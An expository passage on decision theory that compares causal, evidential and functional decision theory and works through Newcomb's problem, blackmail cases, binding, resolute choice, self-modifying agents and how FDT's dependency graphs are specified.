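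We can apply the same trait to blackmail, counting only what each side gains or loses from the episode. Paying leaves the agent 200 behind the researcher, so it is worth −100 − 200α. Refusing leaves both at −150, so it is worth −150. The agent refuses if α is above 0.25, so anyone who would reject the €1 would also refuse to pay the researcher. This counts in the trait's favor, since nobody designed it for blackmail.

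It does less well when we change the numbers. If the virus would cost the agent 400 and the researcher only 150, refusing leaves the agent poorer and further behind, so the agent won't refuse at any value of α. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner with β above 0.1 stays silent if she is sure her twin will, but confesses if she is sure her twin will confess.

Inequity aversion also doesn't fit human behavior perfectly. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that people reject fewer unfair offers when a computer generates them. If people cared only about how much each side ends up with, it wouldn't matter who made the offer. They seem to be reacting to how the other person treats them.

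Reciprocity would explain this better. A reciprocator cares about people who treat her well and is hostile to people who threaten her, so she can consistently be kind to her twin and proud with a blackmailer. She would also pay the driver who rescued her from the desert. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a "hypothetical" form of reciprocity, in which people respond to whether others would have done the same for them, which makes a twin an ideal partner.

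Reciprocity still requires some retuning. Suppose a prisoner cares fully about a twin who stays silent and not at all about one who confesses. She stays silent only if her credence that the twin will stay silent is above 5/13, or about 38%. An agent's hostility to a blackmailer has to be worth more than 50 in one case and more than 300 in another. In transparent Newcomb, the agent has no reason to leave the $1,000, because even if she is grateful to the predictor for the million, taking the thousand doesn't hurt the predictor.

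The strength of the hostility could follow a general rule. Suppose 30% of blackmailers target the agent whether or not they expect it to pay, and the rest predict its response perfectly. Over many encounters, refusing is then cheaper than paying when the damage is less than the demand divided by 0.3. An agent that minded each dollar paid to a blackmailer as much as losing $3.33 would refuse in exactly those cases. With the same desires, it would refuse a demand of $100 if the damage was $150 and pay if the damage was $400.

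But if only 10% of blackmailers attacked regardless, the right figure would be $10. It would be strange for pride to depend on how many blackmailers do this. An agent that kept adjusting its pride to match would be working out which policy does best, as FDT recommends, and then recording the answer as a desire. An agent with fixed pride will refuse too often in some environments and too rarely in others.

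### Choosing well and designing a chooser

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three different questions as one: what an agent should choose given its desires, which desires it would be better off having, and what kind of agent someone should build.

Suppose a trader wants only money and has just received the researcher's threat. Telling the trader that a proud agent would refuse does not help. Changing the agent's desires therefore fails the test of whether a revision deals with the problem as posed, and passing the other five tests would not make up for that.

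CDT can answer the second question without any revision, because acquiring a desire is an act with effects. If 30% of blackmailers attack regardless, a trader that expects to encounter one blackmailer would lower its average loss by $55 million by making itself visibly proud before anybody reads its code. It should therefore be willing to spend up to that much on doing so. Once the threat has arrived, becoming proud would increase its loss by $50 million. So CDT can recommend that a selfish agent become proud before it is threatened, and that it pay if it hasn't.

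As an answer to this question, changing the agent's desires does much better on the six tests. We can describe hostility to threats without mentioning the researcher or her virus. People treat you differently if they can see that you have this hostility, which would be a reason to have it even if nobody had ever thought of Newcomb's problem. The same reason applies to bargaining and trust. The change also preserves CDT's sensible verdicts, since a proud agent still smokes in the lesion case and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. It is weakest on retuning, because the right amount of pride depends on the stakes and on who is making the threats.

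Some of the new verdicts are also unattractive. A desire that spread because it was advantageous is not necessarily a good one to have. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts that Frank began his book with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, an act of needless revenge that brought revenge on the killers. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that in the ultimatum game, commitment only gets the responder a larger share of a fixed sum, and that commitments that harm the common good can also evolve.

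An engineer also may not share the desires she installs. If she builds the trader to make money for her, its pride is worth nothing to her, and every refusal that fails to deter an attack costs her the full $150 million. If she makes it care about everyone equally, it will be a good partner for its twin, but it will see no loss in handing $100 million of her money to a stranger. She has to judge its desires by what they lead it to do across all the situations she expects it to meet.

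Schwarz and his critic are closer on this question than on the others. The critic says he too would build an agent that cares about other people, but he also wants it to have a decision theory that can solve Newcomb's problem. If the engineer expects the agent to meet only blackmailers and business partners, it may not need such a theory, just visible pride and some concern for others. If she also expects it to meet predictors with transparent boxes, she could make it ashamed of taking the extra $1,000, but she would have to guess in advance how much money the next box will hold.

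## Binding oneself in advance

An agent who expects to meet a predictor could keep her desires as they are and fix her later act instead. Before the predictor studies her, she could program a robot to take only the opaque box and arrange for the robot to go in her place. This is binding in the strict sense, because she has no choice left to make once the boxes are set up.

### Why CDT recommends it

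Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and will study the agent next week. If she follows CDT and does nothing now, she will take both boxes, so she can expect $11,000. If she binds herself today to taking one box, the predictor will probably find out and put the million in, so she can expect $990,000. Because the commitment causes the prediction, CDT counts the prediction like any other effect and recommends paying up to $979,000 to be bound.

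CDT does not recommend every commitment that is correlated with a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two commitments, one to take a single box and one never to smoke. The first takes effect before the prediction and the second before any cancer spreads. She would accept the first and reject the second, because giving up smoking has no effect on the lesion.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages. In the first, before the predictor has gathered his information, the agent should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second, after he has gathered it, she should take both boxes. If the predictor scans her brain on Monday and fills the boxes on Friday, a commitment made on Wednesday is too late.

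Burgess agrees that people who take one box in the second stage can expect more money. But that expectation rests on evidence the agent would have only if she took one box. On the evidence she has while deliberating, two-boxing always has the better expected outcome.

Burgess's later paper *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* compares this to the toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You have a good reason to intend to drink it, but once you have the money, you have no reason to drink it.

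If you know this at midnight, though, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. A follower of CDT who plans to one-box has the same difficulty. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) therefore separates two meanings of "binding": having an extra option that leads straight to the result of a plan, as the robot does, and having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. Followers of CDT need the extra option to get richer, because if they use willpower to carry out a plan that CDT rejects, they are no longer following CDT.

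### Whether rational agents need this power

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues for the value of binding with a case that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes deciding within an hour. She must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes only finitely many.

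In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Suppose Eve's choice about one piece doesn't affect her other choices. Taking the first piece then makes her better off by 1/2, whatever she does later, so under CDT she takes it. The same argument applies to every other piece. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself to take ten pieces and stop, she would get about 0.999.

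Planning to stop after ten pieces does not help Eve, because the eleventh will still be worth taking. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, and they accept that if Eve cannot bind herself, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is to recommend taking piece 37.

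Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think that rational agents should welcome the capacity to bind themselves, but that lacking it is not a deficiency in rationality. In their example, Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, even though her reasoning is faultless. Schwarz reads them as drawing the stronger conclusion that ideally rational agents need this capacity, and he has some sympathy with that.

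The abstract of *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* gives a reason to be less comfortable with this. Eve's situation is much like that of someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists usually consider such a person irrational, often because a trader could charge her for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with. Agents like Eve can be exploited in a similar way, though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

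Meacham altogether rejects this excuse, which he calls the Binding Principle. It says that if a theory has a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He objects that if Eve can bind herself, she faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem does not make CDT's advice in the original one any better. Being omniscient would also help her, but that does not excuse a theory's bad results for agents who aren't omniscient.

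Meacham would excuse CDT if no rule could keep Eve in the Garden without her binding herself, but some rules can. One such rule is to do whatever she would have bound herself to do.

He also compares the Binding Principle to a similar defence of CDT, which dismisses bad results that arise only for agents who can't let a chance device choose for them. He finds both defences implausible. Schwarz is not persuaded by the comparison, because he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomize.

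Even if we accepted the principle, it would not solve CDT's difficulty with Newcomb's problem. Meacham describes a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. The agent cannot cause that prediction, so a follower of CDT has no reason to bind herself and receives $1,000.

The principle helps EDT more. In transparent Newcomb, a follower of EDT can bind herself to taking one box before she looks, and she will usually get the million. Binding also helps her in a case that Meacham takes from a later paper by Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

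Whether she is going to win or lose her bet, an agent who follows EDT would rather have bet on the Red Sox, so she always bets on them and loses $7 on average. An agent who follows CDT ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average. If the EDT agent can bind herself before hearing the announcements, she bets on the Yankees too.

### Following a plan without being forced to

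Perhaps an agent could get the benefits of binding just by sticking to her plans. McClennen defends this approach, which he calls resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts it with myopic and sophisticated choice, which the economist Robert Strotz had distinguished. A myopic chooser follows whatever plan looks best now, without considering that she may abandon it later. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it, if necessary by binding herself. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even though nothing forces her to and she would choose differently if she started afresh.

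In Parfit's hitchhiker, a sophisticated passenger who follows CDT knows that she won't pay once she is in the city, so she would give the driver an irrevocable order to pay from her bank account. A resolute passenger doesn't need such an order. She promises to pay, and then pays because that was the plan.

Part of the attraction is saving the cost of the bank order. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during her coffee break, then finds that she wants to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she stops without using a costly commitment. McClennen, as quoted in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, even calls weakness of will a "sign of imperfect rationality". Arntzenius and colleagues, in contrast, do not think that being unable to hold herself to a plan makes an agent any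 less rational.

It is unclear what the earlier decision contributes. *Rational self-commitment* (2007) gives the example of Ulysses deciding to go home, knowing that his friends may invite him into a bar on the way. If he would have declined anyway, he didn't need to decide beforehand. If he expects that he would otherwise give in, the decision alone is unlikely to explain how he gets past the bar. Similarly, either the passenger at the cash machine has a reason to pay now and didn't need the plan, or she has to pay without a reason.

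McClennen answers that the later self also has an incentive to keep to the plan when doing so is best for the agent at both times. This argument is more persuasive for someone who will make many plans than for the passenger, who has already been rescued and may never need another lift.

Resolute choice, unlike binding, revises CDT. The passenger still has two options at the cash machine, can see that keeping the $1,000 has better effects, and pays anyway. Resolute choice also requires her to have made a plan, and an agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction has none.

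### What binding leaves unrevised

The agent who sends a robot gets her million without choosing one box over two. Schwarz says that once an agent has bound herself, she is carrying out her plan, not making a decision. He can therefore hold that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, while agreeing that a rational agent might end up one-boxing. On this view, CDT's account of rational choice needs no change, because it correctly recommended the agent's only real choice, to bind herself.

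A defender of CDT can recommend binding oneself in advance without conceding that CDT gives the wrong verdict once the boxes are full. Under CDT, an agent who has not bound herself should still take both boxes, confess when her twin is in the other cell, and pay the researcher who has released the virus.

According to Schwarz, Wolfgang Spohn thinks we should all bind ourselves to one-box before we know that any predictor is coming. Schwarz replies that we have no idea whether we are more likely to face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon rewards people who would two-box in the original. If both predictors are perfect, being bound to one-box gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. CDT would therefore recommend it only to someone who thinks Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely.

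### An agent that can rewrite its own rule

People can rarely bind themselves completely, but a program might be able to rewrite the rule by which it decides. Soares and Fallenstein use the following case to find out what such a program would do if it began with CDT:

1. At time 1, the agent can rewrite its decision rule.
2. At time 2, someone copies the agent.
3. At time 3, each of the two agents can rewrite its own rule.
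4. At time 4, they play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner.

At time 1, whatever the agent writes into its code will be in the copy too. If it leaves CDT in place, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

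Suppose the agent misses this chance. At time 3, rewriting its own code has no effect on the other agent. Let p be its credence that the other will cooperate. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, it expects 2p. If it keeps CDT and defects, it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Keeping CDT is better by 1 for any p, so it does not rewrite itself. The other agent reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

The agent wants the same thing at both times, but at the later time it can no longer cause the other agent to cooperate. At time 1 it can foresee this and wants to prevent its later self from reasoning on that basis. Soares and Fallenstein work out that, at any time t, CDT recommends that the agent modify itself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best by causal reasoning from the standpoint of t. The modified agent takes one box if the predictor studies it after t, but both boxes if the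 predictor studied it before t.

### Retro Blackmail

A blackmailer can exploit that remaining weakness. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. Before she decides whether to release her virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. She knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will install it. As before, the virus would cost each of them $150 million, and she demands $100 million.

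If the agent is the kind that installs the patch, she will predict this and leave it alone, and it will lose nothing. If it isn't, it will lose $100 million. Yet CDT recommends leaving the patch out. Let r be the agent's credence that she has predicted the patch. Installing it now can't change her prediction, so the agent uses the same r for both options:

- With the patch, it expects to lose (1 − r) × $150 million.
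- Without the patch, it expects to lose (1 − r) × $100 million.

Unless the agent is certain that she has predicted the patch, leaving it out is better by (1 − r) × $50 million. If the agent is certain that she hasn't, r is 0 and the patch would cost the agent $50 million, so it would pay any smaller sum to stop someone from installing the patch. Soares and Fallenstein give the figure of $49 million. If r were one half, the agent would pay only up to $25 million.

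Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that supports different reasoning. The researcher is predicting what an agent with this code will do when offered the patch, so her model of the agent will reach the same conclusion as the agent. If the agent installs the patch, her model will install it too, and nobody will threaten the agent.

Letting the agent patch itself before the researcher obtains the code would not help if she obtains the original version, because the patch wouldn't change the code she reads. Only the programmer who writes that code can cause her to predict a refusal. A programmer who followed CDT would therefore write an agent that refuses, and that agent would not follow CDT. The programmer's role is like that of the parents in Meacham's case, where the prediction is made before the agent's birth.

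The calculation assumes that the agent is sure it isn't the copy under examination. If the researcher makes her prediction by running the code, the copy may be unable to tell whether it is the copy or the real agent. Suppose the agent thinks it might be the copy, wants the real agent to keep its money, and is certain that the other one won't install the patch. If it is the copy, installing the patch saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, installing the patch costs it $50 million. CDT then recommends the patch when the agent's credence that it is the copy is above one third.

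### Whether a theory should recommend itself

At time 1, the copied agent would not choose to follow CDT at time 4, so CDT is not self-recommending in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use. They say we can praise a theory for recognizing its own flaws, but a theory that advises agents to replace it as soon as possible is not a strong candidate for the theory of rational choice.

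A theory can fail to recommend itself without being at fault. Meacham imagines an agent who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. She would now prefer to be someone who always bets on heads, whatever her theory will recommend after she forgets. We can set such cases aside by considering only agents who expect to keep their desires, learn from evidence in the standard way and follow their theory reliably. The copied agent meets these conditions, so we can't set its case aside on these grounds.

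Defenders of CDT can also point out that, whatever theory an agent follows, someone could penalize the agent for following it. If a mind reader is going to fine everyone who still follows FDT tomorrow, an agent who follows FDT has good reason to rewrite itself today. No theory recommends itself in every possible case, so failing to do so in one case does not show that a theory is defective. But in the copied agent's case, the payoffs depend only on whether the two agents cooperate or defect, not on which theory they follow, and an agent who follows FDT would do well without rewriting itself.

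Burgess and Joyce have a better reply. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both accept that CDT's advice changes over time and think that this is rational (Joyce said so in conversation in 2015). At time 1, the agent is deciding about code that two agents will run, while at time 3 it is deciding about code that only it will run. These acts have different effects, so a theory that ranks acts by their effects should treat them differently. At time 1, CDT implies that having code that cooperates will have better effects than having code that defects, because someone is about to copy the code. It does not imply that cooperating at time 4 will have better effects than defecting.

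This reply shows that CDT is consistent, but not that an agent who follows it is well equipped for the problem. The two sides already disagreed about whether that matters when they debated the argument from riches. Someone who thinks rationality should not be a handicap will want a theory to recommend itself here, while Burgess and Joyce will not.

The fact that a decision theory recommends itself is little reason to accept it. Alphabetical decision theory, which picks whichever option comes first alphabetically, would pick itself over causal, evidential and functional decision theory.

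Retro Blackmail is the basis for a different objection to CDT. When agents that follow CDT rewrite themselves, what they become depends on when they do it. Suppose that two identical CDT programs rewrite themselves, one on Monday and the other on Wednesday, and that a blackmailer reads their current code on Tuesday. The first will refuse to pay him and the second will pay. A causal decision theorist can explain the difference, since only the first program rewrote itself while it could still influence what he read. But an engineer who wanted both programs to refuse would have to build that in herself, so she might care which theory they started with.

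### Binding and the six tests

An agent should fix a later act in advance whenever doing so has better effects than leaving it open. This rule doesn't mention boxes or blackmail, and there would be reasons to follow it even if nobody had thought of Newcomb's problem. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely, and game theory has many examples of rational agents who do badly because they can't make credible threats or promises. The rule also gives sensible verdicts on new cases, including Satan's Apple and the pointless commitment not to smoke. Since it changes none of CDT's verdicts, it preserves all the correct ones.

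Binding oneself in advance does less well on retuning, because although the rule stays the same, the agent needs a suitable commitment for each problem she might meet. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that relying on ad hoc commitments is "inelegant, expensive, and impractical", because it takes foresight and planning and can use up resources. If the robot costs $10,000, for example, it is worth buying only if the agent thinks she has more than about a 1% chance of facing Newcomb's predictor. Someone who has never heard of such predictors won't think of buying it. Commitments can also be too crude. An agent who has bound herself to refuse every blackmailer will refuse even one who attacks regardless, unless she thought to make an exception for him and can recognize him.

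Binding does not address the problem as posed. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, and she is not offered a way to bind herself. Even if she should have bound herself earlier, she didn't, and she still has to decide how many boxes to take.

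## Choosing policies, dispositions or decision procedures instead of acts

An agent who failed to bind herself before the prediction can still do what she would have bound herself to do. CDT advises against this, because by then her act can no longer affect the prediction. Several theorists have therefore proposed that she compare her dispositions, her policies, or the possible outputs of her decision procedure instead of her acts. She then does whatever the best of these requires, even if another act would now have better effects.

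Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument for the change on the value of commitment. They say that if it is rational to commit to taking one box, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had committed. Burgess's reply still stands, since a commitment can affect the prediction only if it is made beforehand. So a revision of this kind needs something that the prediction depended on and that the agent can still evaluate after the prediction.

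### Dispositions and intentions

David Gauthier introduced constrained maximization in the 1980s to show that self-interested people can have reason to keep their agreements. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her at each choice. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate with her, even if she would gain by cheating.

Whether constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose the payoffs are again Soares and Fallenstein's (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one into cooperating and defects. In all other meetings, both defect.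 Constrained maximizers then average 1 + rp − (1 − r)q and straightforward ones average 1 + 2rq, so constrained maximizers do better if p/q is above 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q.

This shows at most that the disposition is worth having. Gauthier also needs the claim that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to have. Derek Parfit gave a well-known counterexample, in which a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but his acts under its influence are still irrational.

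By 1994, Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. He now held that someone should continue with a plan only while she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done if she had never adopted it. On this test, the rescued hitchhiker pays the driver, since without her plan to pay she would be dead. The threatened agent gives in, because refusing costs it $150 million and it would have paid only $100 million if it had never planned to refuse. But a researcher who can predict that it will give in will threaten it, so planning to refuse no longer protects it.

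Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory turns Gauthier's earlier idea into a general rule. It ranks dispositions by the effects of having them, and counts an act as rational if it comes from the best one. The agent's disposition was already in place when the predictor examined her and helped to cause the prediction, so it is rational for her to take one box. For the same reason, it is rational for her to refuse the researcher. But one prisoner's disposition has no effect on her twin's, so a rule like this gives her no reason to stay silent in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

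Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box. Causal theorists usually begin their analysis with the act, but Spohn includes the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause it, and says that the predictor bases the prediction on these. The prediction is then an effect of the agent's state of mind, and the state that leads her to take one box has better effects than the state that leads her to take both. But a predictor who scanned her yesterday read yesterday's state of mind, so the argument works only if she is in some sense still determining what that state was. It also doesn't recommend refusal in the blackmail case unless the agent sets aside the fact that the threat has arrived.

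### Policies chosen from an earlier standpoint

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent ranks policies using the credences she had before she received any evidence, then performs the act that the best policy assigns to her current evidence. The programmer Wei Dai proposed a similar theory, updateless decision theory, in 2009. Dai's agent is a program that receives an input and computes what would happen if it gave each possible output for that input. It doesn't use the input to rule out any possible worlds. In a later version, the program chooses its outputs for all inputs at once.

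Both theories recommend taking one box and refusing the researcher. Before any threat, the agent expects to lose $100 million under a policy of paying and nothing under a policy of refusing.

Updateless agents respond to evidence, and differ from other agents only where what they would do on seeing the evidence affects their chance of seeing it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has found by tasting that she prefers hummus. He objects that judging by her earlier credences makes avocado the better choice, which he calls absurd. Abram Demski, who defends these theories, replies that the best policy by her earlier credences is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer.

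However, a causal theory that compares policies by their effects gives the wanted verdict only when the agent chooses its policy before the prediction. If the researcher will read the agent's code tomorrow, adopting a policy of refusal today changes what she will read, so the agent adopts it. In Retro Blackmail, she already has the original code, so a new policy, like the patch, cannot change her prediction. The agent therefore chooses to pay unless it is certain that she has predicted a refusal.

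### How FDT works

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that doesn't depend on this timing, partly because they are interested in artificial agents, which others can copy and predict more easily than people. They write CDT and FDT as follows:

**CDT:** CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

**FDT:** FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of which variables depend on which, x is what she has observed, and V is utility. "argmaxₐ" means the act a that maximizes the expression after it. As before, "do" sets one variable directly and recalculates only the variables downstream of it.

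A follower of CDT sets the variable for her physical act, whereas a follower of FDT sets the variable for what her decision procedure outputs, given her beliefs and observations. The definition of FDT therefore refers to FDT itself. This isn't circular, because the agent's model has to contain a variable for the output, but she doesn't need to know its value in advance.

The two formulas also treat observations differently. CDT conditions on x, so possibilities in which the agent would have observed something else drop out. FDT uses x only to pick which output to vary. An agent who has received a threat varies what the procedure outputs on receiving a threat, and one who hasn't varies what it outputs without one. (When Yudkowsky and Soares work through transparent Newcomb, they print the observation as a condition in FDT's formula too. This must be a slip, since their figures include the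 chance of seeing an empty box.)

Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators on opposite sides of the world to explain how a prediction can depend on a procedure. If both work properly and compute 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other. They think a good predictor stands in this relation to the agent because she has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, whereas a lesion doesn't compute anything about whether the agent will smoke. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and smoking.

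In the main blackmail case, an agent who follows FDT reasons like this:

1. The demand has arrived, so the agent varies what its procedure outputs on receiving a demand.
2. It sets that output to "pay". The researcher's prediction depends on the same output, so in this scenario she expects payment and releases the virus. The agent loses $100 million.
3. It sets the output to "refuse". In this scenario she expects a refusal and keeps the virus to herself, so no demand arrives and the agent loses nothing.
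4. Losing nothing is better, so the agent refuses.

In step 3, the agent imagines that the demand it is reading never came. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is not a false belief, because the agent knows that the demand came and uses the imagined scenario only to compare outputs. Refusing also costs less on average if the researcher errs 1% of the time, so the agent refuses even when it can tell that she has made a mistake, and it then loses $150 million. The same reasoning leads the agent to refuse in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher used the old code to predict the output of the same procedure.

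Causal theorists will object that paying dominates refusing once the virus is out. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance. Paying dominates if the prediction stays fixed while the agent's output varies, but the two sides disagree about whether to hold it fixed.

| Theory | What the agent compares | Standpoint | Newcomb's problem | Main blackmail case |
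|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's early view | Dispositions | Before others read them | One box | Refuse |
| Gauthier's 1994 view | Keeping a plan and never having adopted it | When acting | One box | Pay |
| Fisher | Dispositions, by their effects | Before the prediction | One box | Refuse |
| Spohn | States of mind, by their effects | When choosing | One box | Refuse only if she sets aside the threat |
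| Meacham | Policies | Before any evidence | One box | Refuse |
| Dai | Outputs of a program, later policies | Before any evidence | One box | Refuse |
| FDT | Outputs of the decision procedure | When choosing, without conditioning on observations | One box | Refuse |

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "does not require ad-hoc adjustments for each new decision problem". The formula is the same every time, but it takes the graph G as an input, and they draw a new graph for each problem.

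FDT's verdict on the smoking lesion case depends on how the causal graph is drawn. If cancer replaces the prediction and death replaces the empty box, Newcomb's problem becomes the smoking lesion case with the same probabilities. An agent who follows CDT can use the same causal graph for both, since her act affects neither the prediction nor the cancer. An agent who follows FDT needs an arrow from her decision procedure to the prediction, but no arrow from her procedure to the cancer. This difference is why she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion case.

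Everyone might agree about those two arrows, but other cases are harder. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't model anyone's procedure, so on the most natural reading there is no arrow and FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks the same is true of most ways of predicting people. Demski accepts this verdict for some weak predictors but suggests there may be partial dependence. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent who is one of them and supposes that her own procedure gave a different output might also have to suppose that the other readers chose differently. MacAskill replies that the predictor's use of a simulation was never what made one-boxing attractive, so a theory that recommends it only for some methods of prediction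 has lost much of its appeal.

There may not even be a fact about whether two systems follow the same procedure. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours displays none, and none where ours displays one. It computes the negative of each of our calculator's answers if the sign means the same there as here, but the same answers if the sign has the opposite meaning there. We can't tell which description is right from the wiring alone, because the wiring fits both, and the same would be true of a predictor's model of an agent. Demski agrees that this is a serious problem, but he thinks we already need facts about which computations a physical system performs for other reasons, such as to say which systems can suffer.

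Demski also points out that CDT takes a causal graph as given, but there are established ways to find causal arrows. We can change one variable in an experiment and see whether another changes, and Judea Pearl has worked out in detail what such experiments allow us to infer. However, nobody can make a mathematical function give a different output and watch what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for finding what depends on a function's output perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

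### Supposing that mathematics were different

If a procedure outputs "refuse" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, so an agent who asks what would follow if the procedure had output "pay" is supposing something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that makes a logical statement true and adjusts the agent's other beliefs to match. They admit that nobody knows how to define this operator, so they instead use the "do" operator on a graph supplied in advance.

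Schwarz has three worries about such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. If FDT's supposition works like that, everything follows from it. For example, it would follow that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would both be empty and contain a million.

His next worry is that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood may have credences that break the rules of probability, since she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem supports FDT as well as CDT, but the theorem assumes that the agent's credences still obey those rules after the supposition. It also assumes that an agent evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it, but the threatened agent evaluates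 refusing by imagining that it has nothing to refuse.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT recommends a different act in one problem may hold fixed what it recommends in others. Suppose FDT in fact recommends B in one problem and B′ in another, and the agent supposes that it recommends A in the first. If she may not hold fixed that it recommends B′ in the second, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

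Yudkowsky and Soares consider these difficulties technical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that the agent has to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the output were different. But a mathematician who is unsure about a conjecture is supposing something that might be true for all she knows, while an agent who has worked out that FDT recommends one box must suppose something she knows to be false when she asks what would happen if it recommended two.

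Schwarz questions the need for an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. She would still need to know how the prediction depends on what kind of agent she is, but she wouldn't have to suppose that the mathematics is different.

### Attempts at a general method

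MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised causal graphs give each agent's decision rule its own node. One can read a change in a rule as a change in how the code runs on one machine or everywhere. On the second reading, an agent who varies its own rule also varies its twin's. The graphs make explicit which reading is assumed, but the modeller still has to decide which one a problem calls for.

Demski thinks updateless decision theory is already fully defined for many single-agent problems. We draw the problem as a one-player game in which the agent's choice can appear at several points. In the blackmail case, it appears once in the researcher's model and once in reality, and the agent's policy has to be the same at both. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected utility from the start of the game. Game theorists often also require a policy to be best from each later point onward,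 but updateless theory drops that requirement. This method involves no impossible suppositions. But when we draw the researcher's model as a point where the agent moves, we already assume that her prediction depends on the agent's policy.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism avoids mathematical falsehoods in another way. Its agent considers a set of hypotheses and picks the policy whose worst case is best. With a perfect predictor, the hypotheses are that she expected one-boxing and that she expected two-boxing. If the agent's act contradicts the prediction, the theory counts the result as infinitely good, so it can never be the worst case. The agent therefore takes one box, because the worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one and $1,000 for taking both. The infinite reward only serves to exclude failed predictions, and somebody has to specify what counts as a failure.

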